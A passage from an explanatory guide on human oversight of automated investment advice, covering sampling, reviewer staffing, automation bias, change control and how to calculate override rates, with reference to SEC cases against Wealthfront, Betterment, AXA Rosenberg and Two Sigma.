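Suppose that 50 of the 8,400 untriggered recommendations went to clients who had written similar comments. A random sample of 400 would include two or three of them on average, and the chance of including at least one is about 91%. A reviewer who notices one can suggest a new trigger for comments that mention a date or a planned purchase. The following month, all such cases would go to a reviewer.

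The sample also gives the firm a rough limit on how many unsuitable recommendations the triggers miss. If reviewers find nothing wrong in 400 random cases, the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.75% of untriggered recommendations are unsuitable. As many as 60 of the 8,000 recommendations that went out without review could still be unsuitable. The calculation assumes that the reviewers would have noticed any problem in the cases they checked.

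The European Union's data protection supervisor objects to sampling for two main reasons. Reviewers usually look at sampled decisions after they have taken effect, when the harm may already have happened, and people outside the sample get no protection. The invented firm can address the first objection by holding sampled recommendations until a reviewer releases them, but it has no good way to address the second. It can still follow the supervisor's advice to sample a diverse range of people and to sample more heavily where risk is high. For example, it could double the sample for a month after changing its questionnaire, or include at least 50 cases from clients over 75. It would then have to weight the results when estimating an overall error rate.

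### When the review happens and who does it

The best time to review a recommendation is after the system has completed it and before the client sees it. An earlier review would miss errors in the final portfolio or letter, and a later one may come after the client has acted. Zhu and Cai similarly argue that if an agent does something irreversible before it asks a person, the person is being notified and has no control.

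The firm also has to decide what the software does when nobody reviews a case in time. If the software releases unreviewed recommendations after two days, a backlog will turn human review into automatic approval. Continuing to hold the case and alerting a second reviewer is safer. Delays can still harm clients who are waiting to invest or to get out of a falling market, so the firm should track how long cases wait.

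Reviewers should know enough about investments to build a suitable portfolio themselves, and enough about the system to know how it tends to fail. The EU supervisor recommends including real system failures in training, because research has found that direct exposure to them can reduce automation bias. The house buyer's file would make a good exercise, especially if trainees see only the score and portfolio first, and then the whole record.

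Some cases need a specialist. A general reviewer shouldn't have to decide alone whether a client should give up a guaranteed pension, so the firm can send those cases straight to a pensions expert.

For the largest transfers, the firm may want two reviewers. The second can check the first one's decision, or the two can assess the case independently. Independent assessments avoid the bias of seeing someone else's answer, but they double the time each case takes. Two reviewers can also each assume that the other has read the case carefully. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that neither would take responsibility. The firm should therefore name one person to make the final decision.

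Reviewers may also lose their skills if they only check the system's work. Gaube and colleagues describe a central dilemma in which using AI can weaken the expertise people need to oversee it. Having each reviewer build a few recommendations from scratch every month would help, and would let the firm see whether reviewers can still do so.

### What the reviewer sees

Gaube and colleagues ask whether information is available to an overseer, whether the overseer can notice it, and whether they will interpret it correctly. The house buyer's review could fail on any of these. The comment might be missing from the reviewer's screen, or it might be on the fourth page of a long file. The reviewer might also read it but assume that the software had already taken it into account.

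A better screen would put the client's own words near the top and mark any information that the system did not use. It would also show the proposed portfolio, the charges, the client's other savings and the date when the client needs the money. But a reviewer with 40 fields to read may miss the one that matters. The European Union paper notes that even the colours on a screen can push someone to accept a decision hastily.

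A note explaining why a case was sent for review, such as "possible contradiction in answers", directs the reviewer's attention to the right place. However, if only triggered cases carry a note, reviewers can infer that a case without one came from the random sample and is probably fine. The firm could avoid this by revealing the reason after the reviewer has read the file.

### Whose judgement comes first

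The firm can show the reviewer the system's recommendation first, or ask for the reviewer's own view before showing it. Showing the recommendation first is quicker and lets the reviewer test a specific proposal against the file. Participants in the workshops by Faas and colleagues disliked redoing the AI's work case by case and preferred to look where it was likely to be wrong, which offers some indirect support for showing the recommendation first.

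A wrong recommendation can influence the reviewer. The EU supervisor cites an experiment published in the journal *Radiology* in 2023, in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. The radiologists, including experienced ones, were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong.

Adding an explanation does not reliably solve this. In another experiment that the supervisor cites, Jacobs and colleagues (2021) gave 220 clinicians descriptions of patients and asked them to choose antidepressants. The clinicians chose less accurately when they saw a wrong AI recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. In other research in the paper, explanations sometimes reduced over-reliance and sometimes increased it. A firm should test its explanations on reviewers before assuming that they help.

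Reviewers should notice disagreements more easily if they record their own judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation. A reviewer who reads the house buyer's file and writes "needs the money in two years, keep it in cash" will be surprised to see a portfolio with 60% in shares. The EU supervisor says that this approach, which some clinicians use in radiology, can reduce automation bias. But the paper gives no figure for the size of the effect, so there is stronger evidence that wrong suggestions mislead people than that this remedy works. The supervisor suggests the approach for tasks that are not time-sensitive, which include most investment advice.

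Recording the first judgement also lets the firm count how often reviewers change their minds after seeing the system's recommendation. An external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Without a record of the officers' own initial assessments, that figure cannot show whether they agreed with the system or gave way to it.

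Asking reviewers for their judgement first takes time, and they may stick to a poor first answer. The invented firm could do this in 200 cases a month, spread across all reviewers. They would only need to write down a risk profile and when the client needs the money, rather than build a full portfolio. If this added six minutes to each case, it would take 20 hours a month.

### How many reviewers the firm needs

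The basic staffing sum is short:

- 2,000 reviews × 12 minutes = 24,000 minutes, or 400 hours a month
- 400 hours ÷ 120 review hours per person = 3.3, so the firm needs four reviewers

Two reviewers would give the firm 240 hours, or about 7 minutes per case. Three would allow just under 11 minutes per case. Four would provide 480 hours, leaving 80 hours for anything that takes longer than planned.

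Client calls and cases with judgement first can use up those 80 hours. If reviewers phone one client in ten and each call takes 20 minutes with notes, the calls add about 67 hours. The 200 cases with judgement first add another 20, bringing the total to about 487 hours. That is slightly more than four people have, even without illness or a busy month. The firm can then hire a fifth reviewer, narrow its triggers or accept longer waits. It can also let reviewers spend less time on each case, which is tempting because the number of completed reviews stays the same.

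The calculation depends on the figure of 12 minutes per case, so the firm should measure it. It could ask experienced reviewers to work through 100 varied cases without a deadline and record how long each takes. The average can still be misleading, because a pension transfer that takes an hour takes as long as five ordinary cases.

Seven minutes may be enough to compare a score with a portfolio, but probably not to read a long file, notice something odd and call the client. The European Union paper cites research by Cummings (2017) on aviation which suggests that time pressure can worsen automation bias. Once people have accepted a computer's answer as correct, they tend not to look for evidence against it, and they have even less chance to do so in a hurry. If overrides fall after the firm cuts its review team, the reason could be that reviewers are missing more, not that the advice has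 improved.

Reviewers can also tire. If four reviewers shared 2,000 cases over 20 working days, each would handle about 25 a day, which would take five hours of close reading. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poor at staying alert through long periods of passive monitoring. Phone calls and specialist cases can break up the day, and triggers help by raising the share of cases that contain a problem.

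### The power to refuse

A reviewer needs the power, in practice as well as on paper, to change or block a recommendation, hold it while asking the client a question, or escalate it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could officially override it. But according to the EU supervisor, they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

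At the invented firm, the clearest protection would be a rule that a blocked recommendation stays blocked unless someone senior, outside the sales team, overturns the decision and gives written reasons. The software should also make refusing about as easy as approving. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a two-page form, a reviewer with 25 cases a day has a strong reason to approve.

Faas and colleagues repeat four conditions from earlier research for an effective overseer: the means to intervene, enough knowledge, the right intentions, and control over their own actions, which they may lose through tiredness. Intentions depend partly on character, but a firm can spoil them by setting the wrong targets.

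Speed targets weakened human review in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019 and matched tax records with welfare claims to find supposed overpayments. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but the EU supervisor reports that many processed them without proper review, partly because management set targets for the number of notices issued. Staff had the authority and knowledge to override the system, but their targets rewarded issuing more notices.

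Sales targets create a different conflict. If a reviewer's bonus depends on how much clients invest, moving the house buyer into cash costs the reviewer money. Staff may put the firm's interests first even without a bonus. The EU supervisor describes experiments by Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, some of whom received AI recommendations. Participants were no more likely to follow an AI system designed to be fair than one that was not, and employees tended to put their company's interests above fairness.

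Reviewers should report to compliance or risk, and their pay should not depend on sales or on how many cases they finish or approve. A manager still needs to know if a reviewer is very slow or careless. Having a colleague review some of the same cases gives better evidence of this than counting cases per hour.

A reviewer who expects to be blamed for refusing a recommendation that later makes money will become more reluctant to refuse. The firm may also blame a reviewer for an error that was very hard to catch in seven minutes with an incomplete file. The EU supervisor recommends looking for the causes of errors in the whole system, including its tools and procedures. Before deciding that the reviewer was careless, the firm should at least check what the reviewer could see and how long they had.

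### Whether human review can keep up

Staffing was already difficult at 10,000 recommendations a month. If AI agents made 100,000 decisions a month for the firm's clients, the firm would need 167 people to review them all at 12 minutes each.

Some financial firms doubt that this model can last. In late 2025, the Bank of England held three roundtables with UK-focused banks, large global banks and insurers. The Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026) reports that the rise of AI agents challenged the idea of a "human-in-the-loop". Several participants wanted risk management to put more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what whole systems can do. The summary does not name speakers or give figures, and firms that want to deploy AI have a commercial reason to prefer cheaper controls. Still, reviewing every decision takes more staff time as the number of decisions grows, which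 supports their case.

A separate group of industry, academic and technology experts debated the same question on 9 February. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), one member said that errors may become hard to detect as firms use more AI, and that firms may need to monitor a system's individual components in real time rather than its outputs. Members also discussed circuit breakers, which automatically stop a system when it crosses a set limit, as a possible control for some higher-risk uses.

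Firms could reserve human review for the decisions where it matters most. Mills expects firms to automate lower-risk, routine and reversible activities from start to finish, while higher-risk activities are more likely to need human approval, review or escalation. This is a forecast, and it includes no threshold for separating the two groups. Zhu and Cai take a similar view based on examples of AI agents, in which human involvement often seems most valuable at major decisions and when something unusual happens. They add that these examples don't establish the right threshold.

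At the invented firm, a person could approve a client's first portfolio, any change of risk profile and any large withdrawal, while software handles routine rebalancing within limits. But routine actions can still be risky, as the house buyer's rebalancing showed, so the random sample should include them too.

### What AI checkers can and cannot relieve

Software can do some of the checking. Ordinary code can confirm in all 10,000 cases that the percentages add up to 100, that the charges in the letter match the price list and that the client is allowed to buy the product. A language model can read every comments box and flag details such as a planned house purchase, or compare a suitability letter with the client's record to look for invented reasons. Reviewers then have more time to judge whether the advice fits the client.

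A checker is less useful if it shares the weaknesses of the system it checks. Zhu and Cai warn that errors become correlated when a model is the only judge of its own work, and that a second model given the same misleading information is not an independent check. Giving copies of one model different job titles doesn't solve this. Even a capable checker would have no basis for flagging a problem if it received only the house buyer's score and portfolio. The firm should give the checker the original client record and, if possible, use a model from a different developer, although models with similar training data can still make the same mistakes.

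Reviewers may also come to trust the checker too much and read a file less carefully when the screen shows "passed all AI checks", so the firm could hide that result until they have made a decision. It should also choose the 400 random cases regardless of the checker's results, and compare those results with the reviewers' decisions.

An automated checker cannot take over the legal responsibility of advisers and senior managers, but a good one can save them time. If it cut the average review from 12 minutes to 9, the firm's 2,000 reviews would take 300 hours instead of 400. The firm could use the other 100 hours to review about 660 more recommendations or to phone more clients.

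## Overseeing the algorithm behind all the recommendations

A reviewer who reads one file at a time can easily miss a fault that costs each client very little. Wealthfront, a US robo-adviser, had such a fault in its tax-loss harvesting service, which sells investments that have fallen in value so that clients can set the losses against taxable gains. Under US tax rules, a client who buys the same investment within 30 days has made a wash sale and cannot use the loss for the time being. Wealthfront told clients that it monitored all their accounts to avoid wash sales. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018), it did no such monitoring between October 2012 and mid-May 2016.

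At least 31% of the accounts using the service had wash sales, but these made up only about 2.3% of the losses harvested from 2014 to 2016. In a statement quoted in RIABiz's *SEC clobbers Wealthfront on multiple alleged offenses* (2018), Wealthfront put the average client's harvested losses at 5.67% a year instead of 5.8%. On a $100,000 account, that is $130 less to deduct, or about $30 in tax at a 25% rate. Searching all accounts for purchases within 30 days of a harvested sale would have revealed the problem, which would have looked like ordinary rebalancing to someone checking a single account.

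The SEC faulted Wealthfront for having no procedure to check that its description of the service was accurate. It did not find that anyone at the firm knew the claim was false. The $250,000 penalty also covered improper advertising and payments to bloggers, so the monitoring failure presumably accounted for only part of it.

### How a coding change could affect 4,000 clients

Suppose that a programmer at the invented firm tidies up the scoring code and accidentally counts the answer about investment experience twice. Over the next month, the extra points put 4,000 of the firm's 10,000 clients one risk level too high. (For simplicity, each recommendation here goes to a different client.)

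| Risk level | Clients in a normal month | Clients after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 1,500 | 900 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 2,100 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 2,600 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 2,400 |
| 5 (highest) | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Each recommendation looks plausible by itself. Level 4 is right for many people, and the score on the reviewer's screen matches it. If the 2,000 reviewed cases include the usual proportion of affected clients, reviewers will see 800 of them. Suppose they override 40 because the portfolio seems too risky. Each of the four reviewers then makes ten overrides, or one every two working days, and could easily attribute each one to an unusual client. The other 760 recommendations go to clients, along with 3,200 other affected recommendations that nobody reviewed.

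The fault is much easier to see in the totals. In a normal month, about 50 of the 500 recommendations on each working day are for level 5, and random variation would leave the number between about 37 and 63 on most days. After the change, the average is 100. An alert set at 70 would almost certainly go off on the first day, and would give a false alarm only about once every year or two.

Real clients vary more than this calculation assumes. An advertising campaign aimed at people in their twenties could double the number of clients at level 5 without any fault in the software. The firm should therefore treat the alert as a reason to investigate, and it can compare risk levels within age groups to see whether the clients or the software changed.

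If the firm holds each day's recommendations until this check has run, the head of compliance can suspend the system before any go out. The suspension protects 200 clients whose recommendations are waiting and 3,800 who would have received the wrong level later in the month. It still counts as only one intervention, while the reviewers' overrides would have counted as 40. The log therefore needs to show how many clients each suspension affected.

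Waiting for a monthly report could be expensive. If each risk level raises the allocation to shares by 15 percentage points and the average client invests £50,000, the 4,000 clients would each hold £7,500 too much in shares. A 30% fall in share prices would cost each of them an extra £2,250, or £9 million in total.

### Testing a change before release

The firm could also catch the error before it reaches any client by running last month's 10,000 clients through the old and new code and comparing the results. Tidying up the code should not change anyone's risk level, so 4,000 differences would be a good reason to stop the release.

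This comparison also reveals faults that the totals don't show. If a change moved 2,000 clients from level 2 to level 3 and another 2,000 from level 3 to level 2, the monthly table would look normal.

However, comparing versions does not reveal a fault they share. The invented firm has always ignored the comments box, so the old and new code would give the house buyer the same unsuitable portfolio. To find this kind of fault, the firm needs test clients, such as one saving for a house deposit due in two years, for whom experienced advisers have worked out suitable portfolios by hand.

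Klass and Perelman (2018), in *The Transformation of Investment Advice*, note that the SEC staff's 2017 guidance recommends testing every modification to an algorithm in use. The tests should also check whether the code does what the firm has said it does. Wealthfront could have done this by giving its software a test account in which rebalancing would cause a wash sale.

### Three firms where changes caused harm

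Betterment, another robo-adviser with retail clients, also offers tax-loss harvesting. In January 2016, it began scanning each client's account for losses every other trading day instead of every day, because of limits on its trading volume. It kept advertising daily scanning, which it did not resume until April 2019. The SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023) found that the firm had not analysed how the change might affect clients. About 25,000 clients lost around $1.9 million in potential tax benefits, an average of $76 each.

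Betterment had made this change deliberately, so some of its staff knew about it, but the firm had no reliable way to inform the people who checked its marketing. In July 2017, it adopted a policy that required its chief compliance officer, or someone the officer chose, to assess whether software changes made its disclosures wrong. Some incorrect statements still stayed up for almost two more years. The SEC attributed this partly to poor procedures for communication between engineers and compliance staff, which Betterment did not fix until April 2021. Requiring compliance approval before any change went live would probably have caught the mismatch in 2016.

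Two coding errors did more damage per client, switching off harvesting for about 760 accounts whose owners had switched it on. The first lasted from November 2015 to June 2018 and the second from April 2016 to January 2019. Betterment learned of the first from a client and of the second from an outside adviser. A daily comparison of the accounts that had enabled harvesting with the accounts scanned would have caught both, but for part of this period Betterment had no accurate record of which clients had enabled the service.

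The coding errors cost clients about $1.1 million. Undisclosed limits on harvesting cost clients who combined Betterment's own portfolios with those of outside managers about $1 million more. Betterment paid a $9 million penalty, which went into a fund for affected clients.

AXA Rosenberg used a computer model to invest money for institutions. In April 2007, it introduced a new version of the part that measured risk. Two programmers linked this part to the software that built portfolios, but failed to convert some figures from decimals to percentages. If one part writes 5% as 0.05 and another reads it as 0.05%, the risk appears to be a hundredth of its true size. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), the software therefore gave too little weight to risks that many shares have in common, such as industry risks.

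No independent reviewer had checked the programmers' code, and the firm's simulations missed the error. An employee found it in June 2009 and wanted to fix it immediately, but a senior official told staff to keep quiet and wait for the next version of the risk model. Staff corrected the US portfolios in September and the others by early November. The group's chief executive did not hear of the error until late November, and clients did not hear of it until April 2010.

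Clients had complained that their portfolios held too much in certain industries, which the error had partly caused. The firm blamed market volatility. An independent check of the code could have caught the error before release, and a regular report on industry exposure across all portfolios might have revealed it soon afterwards. The error affected 608 of 1,421 portfolios and cost clients about $217 million. AXA Rosenberg agreed to repay this amount and pay a $25 million penalty. The SEC separately charged Barr Rosenberg, who had created the model, with concealing the error. He agreed to pay $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry.

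The third firm, Two Sigma, manages hedge funds and does not offer retail advice. According to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), employee Jian Wu secretly changed at least 14 investment models between November 2021 and August 2023. Wu allegedly told the firm that the models made original forecasts, when the changes had made them largely copy other Two Sigma models. The SEC alleges that Wu earned millions of dollars in incentive pay this way and that some clients lost at least $165 million, which Two Sigma repaid. Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025) describes a related indictment, in which prosecutors allege that Wu changed the models again to hide the earlier tampering.

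In a separate settled order in January 2025, the SEC found that Two Sigma employees had recognised vulnerabilities in the firm's models by March 2019, but that the firm did not address them until August 2023. Two Sigma paid a $90 million penalty. A system that blocked changes to live models without a second person's approval would have made the alleged scheme much harder. The firm could also have compared the models' forecasts with one another, since supposedly original models should not keep producing nearly the same results.

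### Controlling changes meant to help

Most changes to a model are made in good faith, and some are meant to protect clients. A reviewer at the invented firm who notices the house buyer's comment might suggest a rule that moves the investments of anyone who mentions a house into cash. The rule would help the house buyer, but it would also apply to a client who wrote "I've paid off my house and won't need this money for 20 years".

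A mistake in one of the algorithm's rules could affect thousands of clients, so the firm should test changes to questions, thresholds and model portfolios as carefully as changes to code. Someone who did not write the change should approve it. The firm should record the reason for the change, its expected effect, the test results, and who proposed and approved it.

The firm also needs to keep old versions of the algorithm. The Central Bank of Bahrain's *Design of Algorithm* suggests storing them electronically as one way to track changes. In Australia, firms must keep the documents describing their algorithms for seven years, according to Conventus Law (2016). Seven years is sensible because some of the faults at Wealthfront, Betterment and AXA Rosenberg went unnoticed for more than two years.

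### Who can stop the system

Suspending a system should be easier than changing it, because a short pause usually does less harm than a rushed repair. At the invented firm, the head of compliance or a deputy, acting alone, could suspend the system. Restarting it would require a successful test of the correction and approval from a second person outside the team that wrote the code.

The firm should agree in advance on the reasons for a suspension. Otherwise, a manager who has just launched a product may be tempted to wait for more evidence or for the next scheduled update.

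Employees also need a way to report a fault without going through their own manager. AXA Rosenberg's policy already required staff to tell top management about control failures that had cost at least $25,000 or could cost $100,000. The employees who knew about the coding error didn't follow the policy. In its settlement, the firm agreed to let staff report anonymously to a compliance committee of senior executives.

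A suspension can harm clients too. Stopping all activity might prevent someone from withdrawing money for a house purchase, and a long pause in rebalancing can leave a portfolio riskier than the client agreed to. The firm should be able to stop new recommendations, rebalancing and individual products separately. In the example of the 4,000 clients, it would stop new recommendations and leave withdrawals running.

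Sometimes the right decision is to close the service. WealthBriefing reports that Lime FS, an Australian firm, closed two online advice tools after the regulator reviewed their advice files. Some recommendations contradicted each other or the clients' goals. Reading individual files can expose a faulty system if the errors are obvious enough, but someone still has to recognize that the errors are connected and stop the system.

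### Correcting the advice clients have already received

Suspending the system does not help clients who have already invested. The Australian regulator expects a firm to fix the error and contact clients before it gives advice again, according to Money Management's *Could digital advice tools place licensees at risk of class action?*.

With rule-based software, the firm can find the affected clients by running everyone's original answers through the corrected code. It can then offer to move them to the right portfolio, and it can calculate how much each would have had without the error. AXA Rosenberg hired economists to make this calculation for its clients. They estimated the extra risk in each account for every month of the error and how much it had changed the return.

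Betterment's first corrections were poor. After finding the error that had started in April 2016, it told clients that they might have missed opportunities in 2018 and paid some of them a total of about $28,600 for that year, but it did not address the losses from 2016 and 2017. For the other coding error, it wrongly concluded that clients had lost nothing, so it told none of the other affected clients. It also credited about $9,000 to the clients of an outside adviser who had asked about low levels of harvesting, but did not compensate others with the same problem. Someone independent of the team that made the error should check the list of affected clients, the dates and the calculation.

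If share prices rise, clients at too high a risk level may make more money than they would have in the right portfolio. The firm may owe them no compensation, but it should still contact them, because when prices fall they could lose more than they can afford.

### Monitoring language models

Testing at launch is less reliable when a language model writes the recommendations, partly because the supplier may update the model. Mills points out that AI models are also probabilistic, so the same question can produce different answers.

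Ordinary scoring code gives the same client the same result every time, but a language model could recommend cash for the house buyer in one run and shares in the next. If it recommends the wrong one 2% of the time, the firm would need about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. The firm should run each test client many times and measure how often the model fails. Software can compare the recommended risk level with the correct one, while people read a sample of the letters.

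The firm should repeat these tests whenever the supplier updates the model. It can ask the supplier for a fixed version and advance notice of changes, then run the old and new versions on the same clients before switching. If the supplier will not agree, the firm can run a smaller set of tests every day, because the model could change without any entry in the firm's change log.

Staff can also change a language model's behaviour by editing its instructions. Even a small style edit, such as adding "keep the tone positive", could make thousands of letters play down the risk of loss. The firm should test and approve these edits in the same way as changes to the code.

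The daily count of risk levels is still useful, but it can't show whether a letter gives a false reason for a suitable portfolio. The firm could also track the share of letters that mention possible losses and the share that state when the client needs the money. A sudden fall in either would be worth investigating, even if the portfolios looked normal.

Correcting past advice is harder too. Rerunning old cases may produce different answers, and the supplier may have withdrawn the model version that wrote the original advice. The firm therefore has to save each recommendation and letter, along with the client information, instructions and model version used to produce it. Without those records, the firm could suspend a faulty model and still not know which clients received bad advice.

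## Recording interventions and calculating the rate

The records a firm uses to correct past advice can also show how often its people intervene, as long as the records include approvals as well as overrides. The hypothetical firm would make a full entry for each of the 2,000 recommendations its reviewers check in a month. For the other 8,000, software can save a shorter entry that omits the reviewer's part.

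### What each log entry should hold

Suppose the house buyer's case reaches a reviewer through the random sample. The entry might look like this:

| Field | House buyer's entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Number 4417, chosen at random, reviewer B |
| Original recommendation | £50,000 in the balanced portfolio, 60% in shares, plus the draft letter |
| Model version | Scoring rules 3.2, March model portfolios |
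| Client data used | Questionnaire answers, but not the comments box |
| What the reviewer saw | The client's full file, then the recommendation |
| Decision | Override (material change) |
| Reason | Information the system did not use: £45,000 needed for a house deposit in two years |
| Time spent | 14 minutes |
| Final advice | £50,000 in cash and short-dated bonds |
| Later outcome | Client accepted, bought a house 23 months later, no complaint |

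Published lists of log fields tend to cover only part of this. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026) describes a tool that looks for gaps in compliance with the EU's AI Act. The tool checks logs for the system's identity, the time, the input, the output, the operator and any risk flags. It also identifies logs that cover only a sample of cases or have no link to the system's version. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a common format for work that people share with AI agents. Its override record adds the exact changes, the result and the reason, but not how long the reviewer took. A sample record in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) also includes the professional's view before they saw the AI's advice, along with the exact advice and sources.

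If several AI agents handle a case in turn, the log needs more than one entry. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) describes a chain of records that runs from the source data to the effect of the final action, with one entry for each handoff between agents.

The firm can borrow categories for the reason field from credit card lending, where banks have overridden automated scores for decades. The FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2007), part of the US bank regulator's manual for examiners, describes three common types of override. An informational override relies on facts that the score left out, a policy override applies a special bank rule, and an intuitional override rests on someone's judgement. The house buyer's override is informational. *Model Management Best Practices*, from the credit score company FICO, advises lenders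 to avoid vague codes such as "general" or "miscellaneous". A short written explanation is still useful, because the firm could not learn from "informational" alone that the AI ignores the comments box.

The software can measure how long a reviewer spends on a case, but it should stop the clock when the reviewer leaves the case so that it doesn't count breaks as review time.

The outcome field is easy to misuse. Tasche (2012) points out in *Bounds for rating override rates* that a borrower may default soon after a credit expert raises their rating, and that the default could still be bad luck. Returns are just as poor a guide to the quality of investment advice, so the firm should also record complaints, early withdrawals and the results of later file checks.

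Staff should correct the log by adding entries, never by replacing them. Otherwise, a manager could relabel 30 overrides as wording edits at the end of the month and leave no trace. The log will also contain private information, such as a comment about a bereavement, and Shahid and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive content in a separate encrypted store. The log then holds a reference to each document and a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change.

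### What is lost when a firm keeps only the final advice

If the firm saved only the final advice, the house buyer's file would show cash and short-dated bonds for someone who needs the money in two years. The system would appear to have given suitable advice. Nobody could tell that a reviewer had intervened, so the firm could not calculate an override rate.

A firm that kept only the final letters would also be unable to find out why the original recommendation was wrong. Searching the full log for overrides with the same reason might reveal a dozen other house buyers and lead someone to fix the questionnaire. From the letters alone, the firm would see a dozen suitable portfolios and no sign of a common fault. Nor could it check whether an override had made good advice worse.

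### One month's figures, six possible rates

A firm that quotes an intervention rate has to state which interventions it counted, which recommendations it included in the denominator, and what period the rate covers. In one month, reviewers at the hypothetical firm check 2,000 recommendations. They reject 60, materially change 90, edit only the wording of 50, and approve the other 1,800 unchanged.

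| What the firm counts | Number | Share of 2,000 reviewed | Share of all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejections only | 60 | 3% | 0.6% |
| Overrides (rejections and material changes) | 150 | 7.5% | 1.5% |
| Overrides and wording edits | 200 | 10% | 2% |

All six percentages are correct, and the largest is almost 17 times the smallest. A firm could quote 10% to look vigilant or 0.6% to make its system look accurate.

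The share of reviewed recommendations that are overridden is better for tracking reviewers' behavior. The share of all recommendations overridden shows how much of the firm's advice reviewers changed, but it also depends on how many cases they review. If the firm halved its reviews to 1,000 and reviewers overrode 75, the rate would still be 7.5% of reviewed cases but would fall from 1.5% to 0.75% of all advice.

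The 7.5% override rate does not apply to the 8,000 recommendations that nobody reviewed, because triggers picked most of the reviewed cases for their risk. Suppose reviewers overrode 142 of the 1,600 triggered cases (8.9%) and 8 of the 400 random ones (2%). The 2% rate suggests that reviewers would have overridden about 160 of the 8,000 unreviewed recommendations, whereas the 7.5% rate would give 600.

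### Which changes are material

Only material changes count as overrides, so a firm has to decide how large a change must be to qualify. Tasche describes the same problem in credit ratings, where a model proposes a grade and an expert accepts or replaces it. Counting every case where the expert's grade differs from the model's gives the simplest override rate. Some banks only allow an override if the new grade differs from the proposed one by a set number of steps.

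When calculating its override rate, the invented firm could ignore changes of less than 5% to the amount invested. If 20 of the 90 material changes were that small, the rate would fall from 7.5% to 6.5%. The log should still record these changes so that the firm can recalculate the rate if it later chooses a different threshold.

Some wording edits matter more than small changes to a portfolio. Removing "your capital is guaranteed" from a letter about shares isn't an override, because the investment stays the same, but it corrects a dangerous mistake. A firm should therefore count corrections of false statements separately from changes of style. Shahid and colleagues propose a format with an optional marker for whether the reviewer kept the underlying decision or replaced it. They argue that many edits suggest poor delivery by the AI if reviewers keep its decisions, and poor judgement if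 they replace them.

A firm can also weight the override rate by the money involved. If the 2,000 reviewed recommendations cover £100 million and the 150 overrides cover £15 million, the override rate is 15% by value, twice the rate by number. But a single £2 million pension would count as much as 40 house buyers with £50,000 each, so a few large cases could change the rate sharply. Weighting by money also gives little weight to a client whose entire savings are £5,000. The firm could instead weight overrides by how far they move the client's risk level, so that a move from level 4 to level 1 counts three times as much as a move from 4 to 3. Either weighted figure is best used to supplement the plain count.

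### Changes that never reach the log, and repeated drafts

An adviser who dislikes a recommendation may change the client's answers and run the system again. If the log starts with the second recommendation, it will show that a reviewer approved that recommendation without changes. For credit models, international banking standards published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) require banks to monitor cases in which staff alter the inputs or exclude variables, as well as cases in which they override the model's rating.

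The invented firm should start the log when the system produces its first complete recommendation, and save every later change to the client's data. If the log showed 30 hidden overrides among the approved cases, the total would rise to 180 and the rate to 9%. A correction that a client makes unprompted does not count as an override. But if a reviewer phones the client and discovers the mistake, the resulting change does count, because the reviewer's check improved the advice.

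Language models make it easy to ask for another draft. Suppose a model writes one draft for each of 1,500 reviewed cases and three for each of the other 500, 3,000 in total. Dividing the 150 overrides by drafts instead of cases would lower the rate from 7.5% to 5%. Also counting each of the 1,000 discarded drafts as a rejection would raise it to 38%.

The firm can avoid both distortions by counting cases and comparing the first complete draft with the final advice. An adviser who asks for a warmer tone has only edited the wording, but one who keeps asking until the portfolio contains fewer shares has overridden the model, even if the model wrote every version. The firm should also record the number of drafts per case, since a sudden rise might mean the model has become less useful.

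### Escalations and suspensions

An escalated case counts once, according to the final decision. Suppose reviewers escalate 40 of the month's cases to specialists, who override 15 and approve 25 unchanged. The 15 are already included in the 150 overrides. The other 25 count as interventions but not overrides. Adding them to the overrides and wording edits gives 225 interventions, or 11.25% of reviewed cases.

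Some cases will still be open at the end of the month. If the firm counts them as approvals, its override rate will be too low, especially because difficult cases tend to take longest. It should leave them out at first and update the rate once reviewers decide them. The firm should also record whether a reviewer declined to decide or ran out of time.

Suspensions don't fit into the override rate. Suppose the head of compliance stops new recommendations for three working days because of a data error, delaying advice to 1,500 clients. Counting this as one override would barely change the rate, while counting it as 1,500 would raise it to more than 80%. The firm should list each suspension separately, with its cause, its length and the number of clients affected. Gaube and colleagues also count retraining or redesigning a system as an intervention, and these changes can go on the same list.

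### Whether overrides raise or lower risk

Lenders divide overrides by direction. In a typical scoring system, the bank accepts applicants who score above a cut-off and refuses the rest. Refusing someone above the cut-off is a high-side override, and accepting someone below it is a low-side override. The FDIC gives each its own denominator:

- High-side override rate = refused applicants above the cut-off ÷ all applicants above the cut-off
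- Low-side override rate = accepted applicants below the cut-off ÷ all applicants below the cut-off

A sample table in *Credit Card Lending*, a handbook from another US bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), shows why it helps to calculate the two rates separately. The table's headings call every application an override, but accepting someone who scores above 800 does not contradict the score. Refusals jump below 650, which suggests that this is the cut-off. If so, the bank refused 110 of 1,160 applicants above it, a high-side rate of 9.5%, and accepted 72 of 572 below it, a low-side rate of 12.6%. A combined rate of 10.5% would not distinguish turning away good customers from lending to people who may not repay.

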